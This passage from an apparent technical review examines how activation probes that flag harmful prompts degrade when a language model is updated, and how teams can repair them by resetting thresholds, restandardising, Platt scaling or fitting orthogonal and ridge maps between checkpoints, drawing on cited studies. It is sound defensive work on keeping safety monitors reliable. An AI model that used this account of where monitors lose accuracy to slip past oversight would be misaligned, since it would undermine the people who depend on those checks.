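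Shire and Kim's measurements show that an update can affect two populations differently. They set a threshold on WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts, and updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini. The false-positive rate on WildGuardMix rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of XSTest's safe prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless. A team that checked only WildGuardMix would miss the larger increase and see little reason to reset the threshold.

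The stored prompts should therefore resemble current traffic. The false-positive rate is worth measuring separately for each group of benign requests that the probe tends to flag, because one threshold can't correct different shifts in different groups. The team also needs to trust the source of the prompts, since a few of the highest scores determine a 1% threshold. Resetting the threshold is still necessary after fitting an activation map, because in the same study the mapped probes often missed their false-positive target.

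### How many benign prompts are enough

Shire and Kim average over many splits of the benign prompts, so their results don't show how much luck affects any one reset. A team normally sets one threshold from one calibration set.

One can calculate the resulting error exactly if the prompts are independent draws from the traffic and no two scores tie. For any benign prompt, let u be the share of all benign traffic that scores at least as high. A random benign prompt is equally likely to have any value of u between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n scores, its true false-positive rate is the k-th smallest of n such values. This follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with

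mean = k/(n + 1)

standard deviation = √[k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))].

| Benign prompts (n) | Threshold (k) | True false-positive rate, mean ± one standard deviation | Range with 95% probability | Chance that the rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest score | 1.0% ± 1.0 | 0.03–3.6% | 13% |
| 200 | 2nd highest | 1.0% ± 0.7 | 0.1–2.8% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 1.0% ± 0.3 | 0.5–1.7% | 0.5% |
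| 5,000 | 50th highest | 1.0% ± 0.14 | 0.7–1.3% | Almost 0 |

When k benign prompts score above the threshold and the target false positive rate is small, the standard deviation of the actual rate is about 1/√k of the target. Keeping it to 10% of the target therefore requires about 100 benign prompts above the threshold, or 10,000 benign prompts in total for a 1% target.

The same noise affects detection. In the worked example, a threshold set from 1,000 prompts catches 75% of harmful prompts, give or take about 4 percentage points. With 100 prompts, the threshold would catch about 52% if it fell one standard deviation above its average and about 82% if it fell one below. For a 1% target, 1,000 prompts are a reasonable minimum.

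Setting a threshold takes fewer prompts when the target false-positive rate is higher. With a 5% target, the false-positive rate of a threshold set on 100 prompts has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. Measuring that rate on 200 more prompts adds about 1.5 points of noise, so the rates of 4 to 9% that Lee and colleagues measured are roughly what chance would produce. An update also tends to change the false-positive rate by a smaller factor when the target is higher. In the worked example, a shift of +1 multiplies a 1% rate by about nine but a 5% rate by about five. In Shire and Kim's 18 cells, the rate doubled or halved in 11 at the 1% target and in 6 at the 5% target.

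Teams that need confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%, not just close to it on average, can choose a stricter threshold. With 1,000 prompts, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score leaves about a 3% chance that the true rate exceeds 1%. The average rate is then 0.5%, and the catch rate in the worked example falls from 75% to about 66%. Even with the highest score as the threshold, a team needs at least 299 prompts to get the chance of a true rate above 1% down to 5%. With 100 prompts, that chance is 37%.

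A team with few benign prompts can assume that the distribution of benign scores has kept its shape. It calculates how many standard deviations the old threshold was above the old benign mean, then sets the new threshold the same number of standard deviations above the new mean. This uses every score instead of only the highest few. If the scores are normally distributed, 100 prompts give an error of about 0.5 percentage points around a target false positive rate of 1%, half the error from setting the threshold at the top score.

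The assumption is risky, though. The two-moment model also makes it, and was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 5 of the 22 second-phase combinations where the rate had moved. Shire and Kim tried this method, which they call z-score transfer, on a different type of detector, one that scores prompts by similarity. With the new threshold, the detector caught almost nothing at most layers on Qwen2.5, and its false positive rate on Mistral was 3 to 55 times the target. Collecting more benign prompts is better where possible.

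### Using traffic or the old training prompts

A team without known-benign prompts can reset the threshold using unlabelled traffic and **quantile transfer**, which keeps the flagged share constant. If the old threshold flagged the top 1.74% of traffic before the update, the new threshold flags the top 1.74% afterwards. The probe's direction, weights and offset stay the same.

This works if harmful prompts make up the same share of traffic in both samples. In the worked example, the probe flags 1.74% of traffic when 1% of it is harmful. If harmful prompts rise to 5% of traffic while the model is being updated, the threshold has to rise from 2.33 to about 3.41 to keep the flagged share at 1.74%. The false positive rate then falls to 0.03%, but the probe catches only 34% of harmful prompts, a smaller share than before.

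Shire and Kim found the same problem in real scores. When the share of harmful prompts held steady at 1%, the false-positive rate stayed close to its target. When that share rose to 5%, the probes caught 20.5% to 32.0% of the harmful prompts. At a 25% share, they caught less than 7%.

**Restandardisation** replaces the old activation means and standard deviations with the new model's. Shire and Kim trained their probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. Recomputing the constants by running those prompts through the new model brought false positives to between 1.01 and 1.71 times their target. Computing them from traffic with 1% harmful prompts gave worse results than no repair in eight of nine cells, as did using only benign prompts.

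The overshoot occurs because standardisation sets zero at the mean of the training set. In the worked example, half the training prompts are harmful, so their average score is 1.5, midway between the benign mean of 0 and the harmful mean of 3. If a team recalculates the mean from benign prompts alone, the benign average moves to 1.5. Every score then rises by 1.5, and false positives increase from 1% to about 20%. Using traffic with 1% harmful prompts has almost the same effect. The reference set needs the same mix of classes as the original training set, and reusing the training prompts is the simplest way to get it.

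| Repair | Prompts to run through the new model | False-positive rate divided by its 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | 1,000 stored benign prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| New threshold | 1,000 fresh benign prompts | 0.96–1.02 |
| Quantile transfer, 1% harmful before and after | 1,000 unlabelled prompts | 0.98–1.09 |
| Quantile transfer, 1% harmful before and 5% after | 1,000 unlabelled prompts | 0.12–0.31 |
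| Restandardisation | The probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01–1.71 |
| Restandardisation | 1,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful | 4.7–24.4 |

These are Shire and Kim's descriptive results for the first-phase cells. Shire and Kim favour setting a new threshold over restandardising, even when the training prompts are available, because the new threshold came closer to the target and needs no harmful prompts. Updating only the means, which is equivalent to changing the offset, gave about 76% of the improvement from restandardising. That estimate pools seven updates, and in five of them the improvement was too uncertain to calculate a share.

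Restandardisation may be more useful for compressed models. Shire and Kim report that, in a separate anonymous study, updating a frozen harm probe's means after compression restored most of the detection it had lost at the old threshold, at least on the layers the study focused on.

### Platt scaling with a few labels

Platt scaling uses labelled examples to fit a new scale and offset. It is a logistic regression with the old score s as its only input. It chooses a and c so that

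1/(1 + exp(−(a·s + c)))

matches the labels as closely as possible. In the worked example, with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the correct values are a = 3 and c = −4.5. The probability is then one half at a score of 1.5. After a shift of +1, the correct offset becomes −7.5 and the scale stays at 3. After a stretch by 1.5, the scale becomes 2 and the offset stays at −4.5.

The probabilities depend on the share of harmful prompts in the labelled set. A score of 2.33 corresponds to a 92% probability of harm when half the prompts are harmful, but 11% when 1% are harmful. A team that calibrates on a balanced set can correct for a 1% share by adding ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, to c. The correction doesn't change the ranking and is unnecessary if the team only wants a threshold with a given false-positive rate.

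An offset fitted to few labels is noisy. In the worked example, if the scale is already known and the labelled set is balanced, the standard error of the offset is about 0.15 with 100 labels, 0.21 with 50 and 0.47 with 10, in units of the old score. If a team uses the fitted offset to move its 1% threshold, an offset one standard error too high or too low gives the following false-positive rates.

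| Labelled prompts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% or 1.5% |
| 50 | 0.6% or 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.3% or 3.2% |

These figures are approximate, especially for 10 labels, and also fitting the scale adds error. With five harmful and five benign prompts, the two groups' scores often don't overlap at all. The best fit then has an infinite scale, so the method needs either a penalty on a or labels slightly softer than 0 and 1. The calculation also assumes normally distributed scores with equal spreads. For a simple threshold, labelling 100 prompts has no clear advantage over scoring 1,000 stored benign ones.

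No known study directly tests Platt scaling or a fitted offset with 10 to 100 labels on an updated language model. Duan included score calibration in a series of increasingly demanding repairs, but a less demanding one fixed every stale probe before calibration was needed. Success also depended on AUROC, which a positive rescaling can't improve. The study therefore gives no evidence about how well calibration restores thresholds or probabilities.

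Unlabelled scores cannot fully replace labelled ones. If the average score in the worked example rises by 0.12, the update may have shifted every score by that amount, or the share of harmful prompts may have risen from 1% to 5%. Only the first change calls for a new offset. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of probes on vision-language models, which found that further training mostly shifted the probes' scores. The study also proved that no correction based on unlabelled scores alone can give accurate probabilities after every possible update.

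The closest available evidence comes from fixed models whose traffic changed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) used Platt-scaled probes on safety classifiers' internal states to estimate the probability that each of the classifiers' decisions was wrong. On test data, these estimates differed from the observed frequencies by 0.011 to 0.014 on average. Sandoval and Topcu then added new categories of harmful content to the traffic of one classifier, Llama-Guard-3, and updated the probes with a limited number of new labels. The updated probes met the earlier standard again in 79 of 100 trials. The updates could change the probes as well as the calibration, so the result doesn't show what Platt scaling would achieve alone. If the classifier needs fine-tuning, the procedure refits the probes on the classifier's new activations.

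## Fitting an orthogonal or affine map between two checkpoints

If a probe ranks prompts poorly after an update, it needs a new direction. A team can get one without labels by fitting a map from the new model's activations to the old model's. The map can be a rotation or reflection (an orthogonal map) or a general linear map with an offset (an affine map). *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on retrained film recommenders and found that old classifiers worked better with the orthogonal map. Another limitation of the usual affine fit is that, for any single probe, it gives the same result as training a new probe to copy the old one's scores, including its mistakes.

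### The procedure

Let h be the old model's activation for some input and h′ the new model's activation for the same input.

1. Collect prompts that resemble the traffic the probe will monitor. They need no labels.
2. Run them through both checkpoints and record h and h′ at the same layer and the same token positions.
3. Calculate the mean old activation m and the mean new activation m′, and subtract each from its own set.
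4. Fit a matrix A that brings A(h′ − m′) as close as possible to h − m.
5. Set c = m − Am′, so that h ≈ Ah′ + c.
6. Apply the old probe to Ah′ + c.

As the first section showed, one can build the map into the probe's weights, so it does not have to run in production. Substituting it into the old probe's score gives

w·h + b ≈ w·(Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b),

so the new weights are Aᵀw and the new offset is w·c + b. If the old probe standardises its inputs, the team should first fold those constants into w and b.

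Because the substitution is exact, any error comes from the fit between the two models. Truong and Phan (2026) tested this in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* on five small networks trained separately to recognise handwritten digits. They used an orthogonal map to move each network's output layer into another network's coordinates. The moved layer reproduced its original outputs almost to the limit of computer precision when it was given its own network's activations in those coordinates. Its outputs were off by 12 to 19% when it was given the other network's activations for new images.

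A team should therefore keep some prompts out of the fit and compare the old and repaired probes' scores on them. This needs no labels either, but it only measures how closely the repaired probe matches the old one.

A linear relationship has some theoretical support. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers two models that give identical output scores for every input. Each model computes those scores by multiplying its final activation (h or h′) by a matrix (Λ or Λ′), so Λh = Λ′h′. If the columns of Λ are linearly independent, we can solve for h as a fixed linear function of h′. Biases in the output layer can add an offset.

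Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models with similar outputs. But both results concern the final layer, while many probes use earlier ones. An update that changes the model's behaviour also breaks the assumption of equal outputs. The argument does not require the map to be orthogonal.

### Probes and displacements follow different rules

The repaired probe uses the transpose of the map from new to old. Transferring a displacement, a vector added to an activation to change the model's behaviour, requires the map from old to new. If h′ ≈ Fh + f, then adding δ to the old activation corresponds to adding F(h + δ) + f − (Fh + f) = Fδ to the new one.

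Suppose an update doubles the first of two coordinates and leaves the second unchanged. A displacement of (1, 0) in the old model becomes (2, 0) in the new one. But a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores as before, because the first coordinate is now twice as large. Transforming the probe as if it were a displacement would give weights of (2, 1), making the first weight four times as large as it should be.

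The two rules agree when F is orthogonal. The map from new to old is then the inverse of F, which equals its transpose, and transposing again gives F.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much performance probes lose when they are moved between unrelated models with the wrong rule. Probes moved into Gemma-3-12B kept 86 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe with the correct rule, but only −10 to 17% with the wrong one. Between the other models, probes moved with the wrong rule still kept 62 to 87%, so a team could make this mistake and see only a moderately disappointing repair.

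The rule also applies to a probe whose weights are the difference between two class means. The new model's mean difference is close to F times the old one, but using it as the probe's weights will not generally reproduce the old scores.

### The orthogonal solution

The matrices X and X′ hold the centred old and new activations, respectively, as columns in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖QX′ − X‖², the sum of squared differences between the entries of QX′ and X.

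Peter Schönemann published the standard solution in 1966. It takes three steps:

1. Calculate M = XX′ᵀ.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries.
3. Set Q = UVᵀ.

Expanding the squared difference shows why this works. Q does not change the total length of X′, so the only term that depends on Q is −2 times the trace of QᵀM. That trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀQᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when Q = UVᵀ, which makes all of those diagonal entries equal to 1.

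For example, suppose four prompts have two-dimensional activations, and the old probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The update rotates every activation by about 53 degrees (cosine 0.6, sine 0.8).

| Prompt | Old activation | New activation | Old score | Frozen probe | Orthogonal map | Ridge map, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | −0.6 | −1 | −0.67 |
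| C | (0, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The frozen probe now ranks D above A and C below B. M has rows (1.2, 1.6) and (−6.4, 4.8), and its singular values are 8 and 2. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives Q, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53 degrees in the opposite direction. The new weights Qᵀw = (0.6, 0.8) restore all four scores. If the update had also moved the mean activation from (0, 0) to (5, 0), the new offset would be −3.

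An orthogonal map preserves all lengths and dot products between activations, so it can only be accurate if the update roughly preserved them too. Maystre and colleagues show that if the root-mean-square change in dot products between pairs of d-dimensional activations is δ, the best orthogonal map leaves a mean squared distance of at most √(2d)·δ between the two checkpoints' activations.

At a width of 4,096, √(2d) is about 90. For activations scaled to length 1, the best orthogonal map always achieves a mean squared distance of 2 or less, so the guarantee is useful only if δ is below about 0.02. Maystre and colleagues found that actual distances between text-embedding models were well below this worst case. Before choosing a map, a team can calculate δ from its own unlabelled pairs.

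If the update stretched all activations by a common factor, Q alone cannot undo it. Multiplying Q by a single scale can, and the best value is the sum of the singular values divided by ‖X′‖². This scaling shifts scores relative to the old threshold without changing their ranking.

### The ridge solution

An affine map can also stretch some directions more than others. The usual way to fit one is ridge regression, which minimises

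‖AX′ − X‖² + α‖A‖²,

where the penalty α keeps the entries of A small. The solution is

A = XX′ᵀ(X′X′ᵀ + αI)⁻¹.

With α = 0, the example gives the same map as Procrustes. With α = 1, the new probe weights are (0.4, 0.53) instead of (0.6, 0.8), so they point in the right direction but make every score a third smaller. The penalty shrinks the map more along directions where the activations vary less, and in the example they vary least along the direction the probe uses. Teams normally choose α by testing several values on prompts held out from the fit.

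| | Orthogonal map | Affine map fitted by ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Free numbers in the matrix at width d | d(d − 1)/2 | d² |
| At width 4,096 | About 8.4 million | About 16.8 million |
| What it can undo | Rotations and reflections | Any invertible linear change |
| Length of the new weight vector | Same as the old one | Can change; the penalty makes it shorter |
| Directions absent from the paired prompts | Mapped arbitrarily | Ignored |

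Both maps also include an offset c, which has 4,096 entries. Both are quick to fit because the main step is a single decomposition or linear solve with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

### A ridge map copies the old probe's scores

Repairing one probe does not require fitting the whole affine map, which contains 16.8 million numbers, because the repaired probe has only 4,096 weights and an offset. The following is a derivation, not an experimental result.

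The old probe's centred scores on the paired prompts are s = Xᵀw. Suppose a team ignores the old activations and trains a new probe v by ridge regression to predict these scores from the new activations. It minimises ‖X′ᵀv − s‖² + α‖v‖², and the solution is

v = (X′X′ᵀ + αI)⁻¹X′s = (X′X′ᵀ + αI)⁻¹X′Xᵀw = Aᵀw.

The ridge map gives exactly these weights. The two methods agree for any number of prompts, as long as they use the same prompts and the same α and neither penalises the offset. The result doesn't hold for an orthogonal map, because the orthogonality constraint prevents the coordinates from being fitted separately.

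A team that expects an update can therefore save only the probe's score for each prompt instead of the whole activation. For ten thousand prompts, that takes about 40 kilobytes instead of 80 megabytes. The team can also choose α to predict that probe's scores well, rather than as a compromise across all 4,096 coordinates. Saving the activations is better if the team has many probes at one layer or may want to try an orthogonal map.

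The derivation also shows that this repair trains the new probe to reproduce the old probe's scores, without rewarding it for detecting harm. If the old probe gave a harmless question about killing a computer process a score of 3, the new probe is trained to give it 3 as well. The new probe can still outperform the old one by accident, because it cannot reproduce errors that cannot be predicted linearly from the new activations.

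Copying would also be wrong if the property itself had changed in the model, as may have happened in Nutter and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

Regression also tends to shrink the spread of the scores. Without a penalty, the standard deviation of the predicted scores on the fitting prompts equals the standard deviation of the old scores times the correlation between predicted and old scores. A correlation of 0.8 therefore leaves 80% of the spread, and a penalty usually reduces it further.

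In the running example (benign mean 0, harmful mean 3, standard deviation 1, threshold 2.33), suppose the team can recover the old score from the new activations only with added random noise of standard deviation 0.75, and fits the regression on benign prompts. The best prediction of the old score is the noisy score multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.75²) = 0.64. This reduces the standard deviation of benign scores to 0.8 and the harmful mean to 1.92. At the old threshold, false positives drop from 1% to about 0.2%, but the catch rate drops from 75% to about 30%.

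Lowering the threshold to 1.86 restores the 1% false-positive rate and raises the catch rate to 53%. The rest of the loss comes from the noise, which no threshold can remove. The team should set the new threshold on benign prompts that it left out of the fit.

### Fewer prompts than dimensions

A thousand centred activations span at most 999 dimensions. In a model of width 4,096, the paired prompts contain no information about how the other 3,097 or more dimensions correspond between checkpoints. The orthogonal and affine maps treat those dimensions differently.

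The ridge map sends those dimensions to zero, so the repaired probe ignores them. This is cautious but loses any signal they carry. In the Procrustes solution, they have singular values of zero, and any choice of the matching columns of U and V fits equally well. Software still returns a complete orthogonal matrix, so part of Aᵀw may depend only on the details of the algorithm. Dropping the columns with zero singular values avoids this and makes the map ignore the same dimensions as the ridge map.

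Including the old probe's training prompts in the paired set can solve much of this problem. A logistic-regression probe trained with a squared-weight penalty has weights equal to a weighted sum of its training activations, as setting the derivative of its objective to zero shows. If the pairs include all the training prompts, w therefore normally lies within the dimensions that the pairs cover, and the Procrustes fit determines Qᵀw completely. This holds when the team fits the map in the same standardised coordinates that it used to train the probe. The fit doesn't need the prompts' labels, but the resulting Qᵀw may still be inaccurate.

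Truong and Phan tested how much the arbitrary part of the map mattered in their digit networks. The networks' activations had 512 coordinates but occupied only 45 to 50 dimensions, and randomising the map on the remaining dimensions had no measurable effect on the outputs. The errors they found therefore came from real differences between the networks. However, their training method compresses activations unusually strongly, so more of the map may be undetermined for a language model.

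Maystre and colleagues also varied the number of texts they used to fit orthogonal maps between embedding models, whose vectors had at most 1,024 numbers. Search quality stopped improving at roughly 10,000 texts. Vectors with 4,096 numbers could require more.

A team can get more activation pairs by using several tokens from each prompt. Applying an affine map to averaged activations gives the same result as mapping each activation and then averaging, so a map fitted on single tokens also works for a probe that averages over tokens. But activations from the same prompt tend to be similar, so 100 tokens from each of 1,000 prompts provide much less information than 100,000 separate prompts.

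### A few very large coordinates

Both methods minimise squared error, so they give the most weight to the coordinates with the largest values. Language models often have a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, a map that predicted the large one perfectly and ignored the others would explain 71% of the total variance but be useless for most probes. A better test than variance explained is how well the map predicts the old probe's score on held-out prompts.

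Large values can also distort the map itself, especially when they occur in only a few prompts. For example, suppose 1,000 ordinary prompts have activations with two uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the update leaves them unchanged. The correct map is then no rotation. But if one more prompt's activation moves from (100, 0) to (80, 60), it contributes so much to M that the fitted orthogonal map rotates every activation by 31 degrees. Unpenalised least squares would also turn a probe that uses the second coordinate by 33 degrees.

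Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in its own model before fitting reduces the influence of coordinates that are always large. If D and D′ are diagonal matrices of the old and new standard deviations, the complete map is DQD′⁻¹. If Q is the identity, this is the restandardisation from the previous section. To test whether isolated outliers affect the fit, a team can refit without the prompts that have the largest activation norms and check whether Aᵀw changes.

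### Evidence from retrained recommenders

Recommendation systems have a similar maintenance problem. They represent each film or user as a vector called an embedding, which other software uses as input. Retraining the system changes all of these vectors.

Maystre and colleagues trained four versions of a film recommender on MovieLens, a public collection of ratings. Each version used six months of data, starting one month later than the previous version's. Each had about 600,000 ratings by roughly 6,000 users, and represented each of about 9,000 films by eight numbers. The training objective depends on dot products between user and film vectors. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change these dot products, so two versions can make the same recommendations with very different coordinates.

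The researchers then trained a logistic-regression classifier for each of the 19 genre labels on the first version's embeddings and applied these classifiers to the later versions' embeddings of films held out from training. This closely resembles using an old probe on a new checkpoint. AUROC averaged over the 19 genres was higher with the orthogonal map than with the best-fitting general linear map. Maystre and colleagues show these averages only in a chart, so the result supports a ranking of the two methods but not a precise estimate of the gap.

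Too little data is an unlikely explanation, since the general map has only 64 numbers in its matrix and each later version shared more than 8,000 films with the first. The score-copying result suggests a different explanation. The general map gives the closest linear copy of the old classifiers' scores on the films used to fit it, but the closest copy is not necessarily the best genre classifier. Minimizing squared error shrinks directions that changed between versions, even if they still carry information about genre, while an orthogonal map doesn't shrink any direction.

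The researchers' tests on text search fit this explanation. They embedded documents with one model and queries with another, then mapped the query embeddings into the document model's space. Orthogonal maps consistently gave better search results than general linear maps when the query model was the stronger one, but general maps sometimes did better when it was weaker. An updated model is usually meant to be stronger than the one it replaces, so these results favour trying the orthogonal map first.

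Maystre and colleagues also tried three ways of training the recommender so that its new embeddings would stay compatible with the old ones: starting from the old embeddings, penalising movement away from them, and learning the embeddings and a linear map together. On the film classifiers, all three beat both maps. They also beat classifiers retrained on the new embeddings, so part of their advantage came from better embeddings rather than better alignment. A team that only monitors somebody else's language model can't use these methods because it doesn't control the model's training.

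Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, report results from a larger system at Netflix. They put each version's embeddings into a standard form, then fitted an orthogonal map using only the vectors for the items that Netflix recommends. When applied to the users' vectors, the method raised the average cosine similarity between a user's old and new vectors from 0.013 to 0.82 after two weeks, and from 0.014 to 0.75 after four weeks. These figures do not measure the accuracy of any classifier.

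In both studies, the systems' coordinates are new and essentially arbitrary each time they are trained from scratch. Fine-tuning a language model starts from the old weights and changes the coordinates less, so there may be less for a map to repair. A film vector with eight numbers is also much easier to align than an activation with 4,096. The recommender results are a reason to test orthogonal maps on stale safety probes, as Duan did, but they don't predict how much AUROC the maps will recover.

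### Old activations, identical inputs and matched layers

The team needs either the old checkpoint or its saved activations. To repair just one probe with ridge regression, the team needs only the saved scores and their prompts.

Both models must also receive the same input. For a probe that uses the last token, this includes the system prompt and the chat formatting. If the new model requires different formatting, the last tokens no longer match, and the map will mix the effects of the new format and the update. Pairing only the tokens inside the user's message avoids most of this, but the old probe must then use those tokens too. A change of tokenizer causes a similar problem, though averages over the whole message can still be paired.

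A fine-tuned model normally has the same layers as its predecessor, so the team can use the same layer number in both. If the successor has a different number of layers, the team can fit a map from each of several candidate layers and keep the map that best predicts the old scores on held-out prompts. If the activations also differ in width, ridge regression works unchanged, while an orthogonal map requires padding the shorter vectors with zeros.

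When a model is updated repeatedly, a team has to choose which version to align each new one to. Zielnicki and Hsiao align each new version to the previous aligned version, to avoid keeping the first version's embeddings. This is equivalent to aligning to the first version only if the previous version matches the first perfectly after alignment, though they describe it as exactly equivalent whenever the set of items is fixed. When the match is imperfect, each fit adds its own error, and a probe that has passed through five maps may be much worse than one that has passed through a single map. A team that keeps the original activations can fit every new map directly to the model on which it trained the probe.

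## Testing fitted maps on stale safety probes

The main evidence that fitted maps can repair safety probes comes from Duan. In each of 111 cases where an update had damaged a probe, a map fitted without labels met Duan's standard for a successful repair, which measures only how well the probe ranks prompts. When Shire and Kim fitted maps for other updates and kept the old thresholds, the probes still ranked prompts well, but many flagged the wrong share of benign prompts. A third study, of models at successive stages of training, found that a mapped probe can rank prompts worse than the frozen one.

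### Which updates damaged the probes

Duan tested three common ways of changing a deployed model. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by keeping its original weights fixed and training an adapter, a set of small matrices whose product is added to those weights. QLoRA trains the same kind of adapter on a quantised model.

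The models were the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and each had four kinds of probe. The privacy probe separates texts that contain personal information from texts that don't. The harmfulness probe separates harmful from benign prompts in WildGuardMix, and the refusal probe separates unsafe from safe prompts in XSTest. The fourth kind detects high-stakes situations, but Duan built its prompts from templates, so its results are weaker evidence about real traffic.

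Duan trained each probe at six layers and on five random subsamples of its training data, then tested it before and after each of twelve updates. Five updates were quantisation methods. Three were LoRA adapters trained on general instructions, safety data and privacy data, and three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The twelfth was a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data. Three of the quantised models were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells, where a cell is one probe, at one layer and from one subsample, tested on one update.

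| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | None |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact cut-off for a large drop. When Duan varied the cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, large drops stayed below 7% of cells for quantisation and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the 720 merged cells add little evidence to the other 720.

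It is less clear that QLoRA is worse than LoRA. The QLoRA row covers only safety data, while the LoRA rows average over three datasets. Safety data damaged the harmfulness probes more than privacy data did, so some of the ten-point difference may come from the difference in datasets.

Privacy probes degraded most. Their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 360 of 630 cells. Quantisation caused only 16 such drops across all four kinds of probe, so fine-tuning must have caused at least 344 of the 360. This means AUROC fell by that much in about 82% or more of the 420 cells in which Duan tested a privacy probe on a fine-tuned model. It ended below 0.70 in 43% of those 420 cells.

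Duan suggests two reasons. The first is that personal information is a narrow feature of a text, and the model may represent it along directions where activations vary little, which fine-tuning can displace more easily. The second is that one of the datasets trained the model to rewrite text without personal information. But training a behaviour doesn't always damage the probe for it. Refusal probes were the most stable of the four, with large drops in only 8% of cells, even though several of the updates used safety data.

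These numbers come from small test sets. Each task has at most 1,000 prompts, with 30% held out, so a test has about 150 prompts in each class. At that size, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02. Duan also recorded how many positives each probe detects at a 1% false-positive rate. For harmfulness probes, the median fell by 10 percentage points across all updates, although median AUROC fell by only 0.024. But with 150 benign prompts, a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false positive, so the detection rate in any one cell is very noisy.

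A team with many probes may not be able to retest them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only facts available before the update, such as the layer, the kind of update and the old probe's accuracy. For a kind of update missing from the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. For a language model missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a difference smaller than the 0.05 Duan had set as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. A team can use the predictions to help decide which probes to retest first, but not as a substitute for retesting.

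### The repair ladder

Duan arranged five options in order of cost:

1. Leave the probe alone.
2. Fit a map on unlabelled pairs of activations and apply the old probe to the mapped activations.
3. Recalibrate the scores.
4. Train a new classifier on a few labels.
5. Retrain the probe on the full labelled set.

Each cell received the least resource-intensive option that recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or restored it above 0.70. Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, shared by all its probes. Fitting and testing used separate prompts.

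The repair test covered 216 cells, 54 for each kind of probe, across three fine-tuning updates. In 105 cells, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair. In the other 111, the map met the standard, so no cell went on to options 3 to 5.

| Probe | Cells needing repair | AUROC before the update | Frozen probe after the update | Mapped probe after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 of 54 | 0.855 | About 0.71–0.73 | 0.853–0.861 |
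| Harmfulness | 27 of 54 | 0.951 | 0.93 after privacy training, lower after safety training | 0.954–0.958 |
| High-stakes | 24 of 54 | Not reported | 0.013–0.045 lower than before | Not reported |
| Refusal | 9 of 54 | Not reported | 0.001–0.010 lower than before | Not reported |

Across the three updates, the maps recovered 92 to 102% of the lost AUROC for privacy probes and 99 to 111% for harmfulness probes. The values above 100% don't show that mapping improved a probe, because the mapped harmfulness probes beat the originals by less than 0.01 AUROC on a few hundred prompts.

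Duan also ran two controls. One replaced the fitted map with a random orthogonal matrix, which points the probe in a random direction, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5. For a privacy probe that had fallen from 0.855 to 0.715, that would be a recovery fraction of about −1.5. The other fitted the map after shuffling the pairs, so that each new activation was matched with an old activation from a different prompt. This preserved the averages but removed the information about which activations belonged together. Both controls produced large negative recoveries, so the fitted map's benefit came from the correspondence between the two models.

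Something simpler than a full map, such as restandardising each coordinate, probably would not have worked. The controls don't rule this out, but in Laubrock's results such rescaling did not prevent large losses at the last position of the prompt, which Duan's probes also read.

### Why 111 out of 111 is weaker than it sounds

Taken literally, the half of the success rule that requires an AUROC above 0.70 hardly tests anything. In Duan's benchmark, fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 752 cases, but to below 0.70 in only 231 of them. In the other 521 (69%), the AUROC was above 0.70 before any repair. A map could lower a harmfulness probe's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.75 and still meet this requirement.

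Duan must have applied the rule more narrowly. The typical damaged privacy probe was slightly above 0.70, yet 51 of 54 counted as needing repair. Duan doesn't explain how the two conditions combined or how large a loss had to be before a cell needed repair.

This matters less for the privacy and harmfulness probes, whose reported recoveries are far above one half, than for the 33 high-stakes and refusal cells, where the only published result is that the map passed. Most of the probes in those cells had also lost little performance, so their recovery fractions are unreliable.

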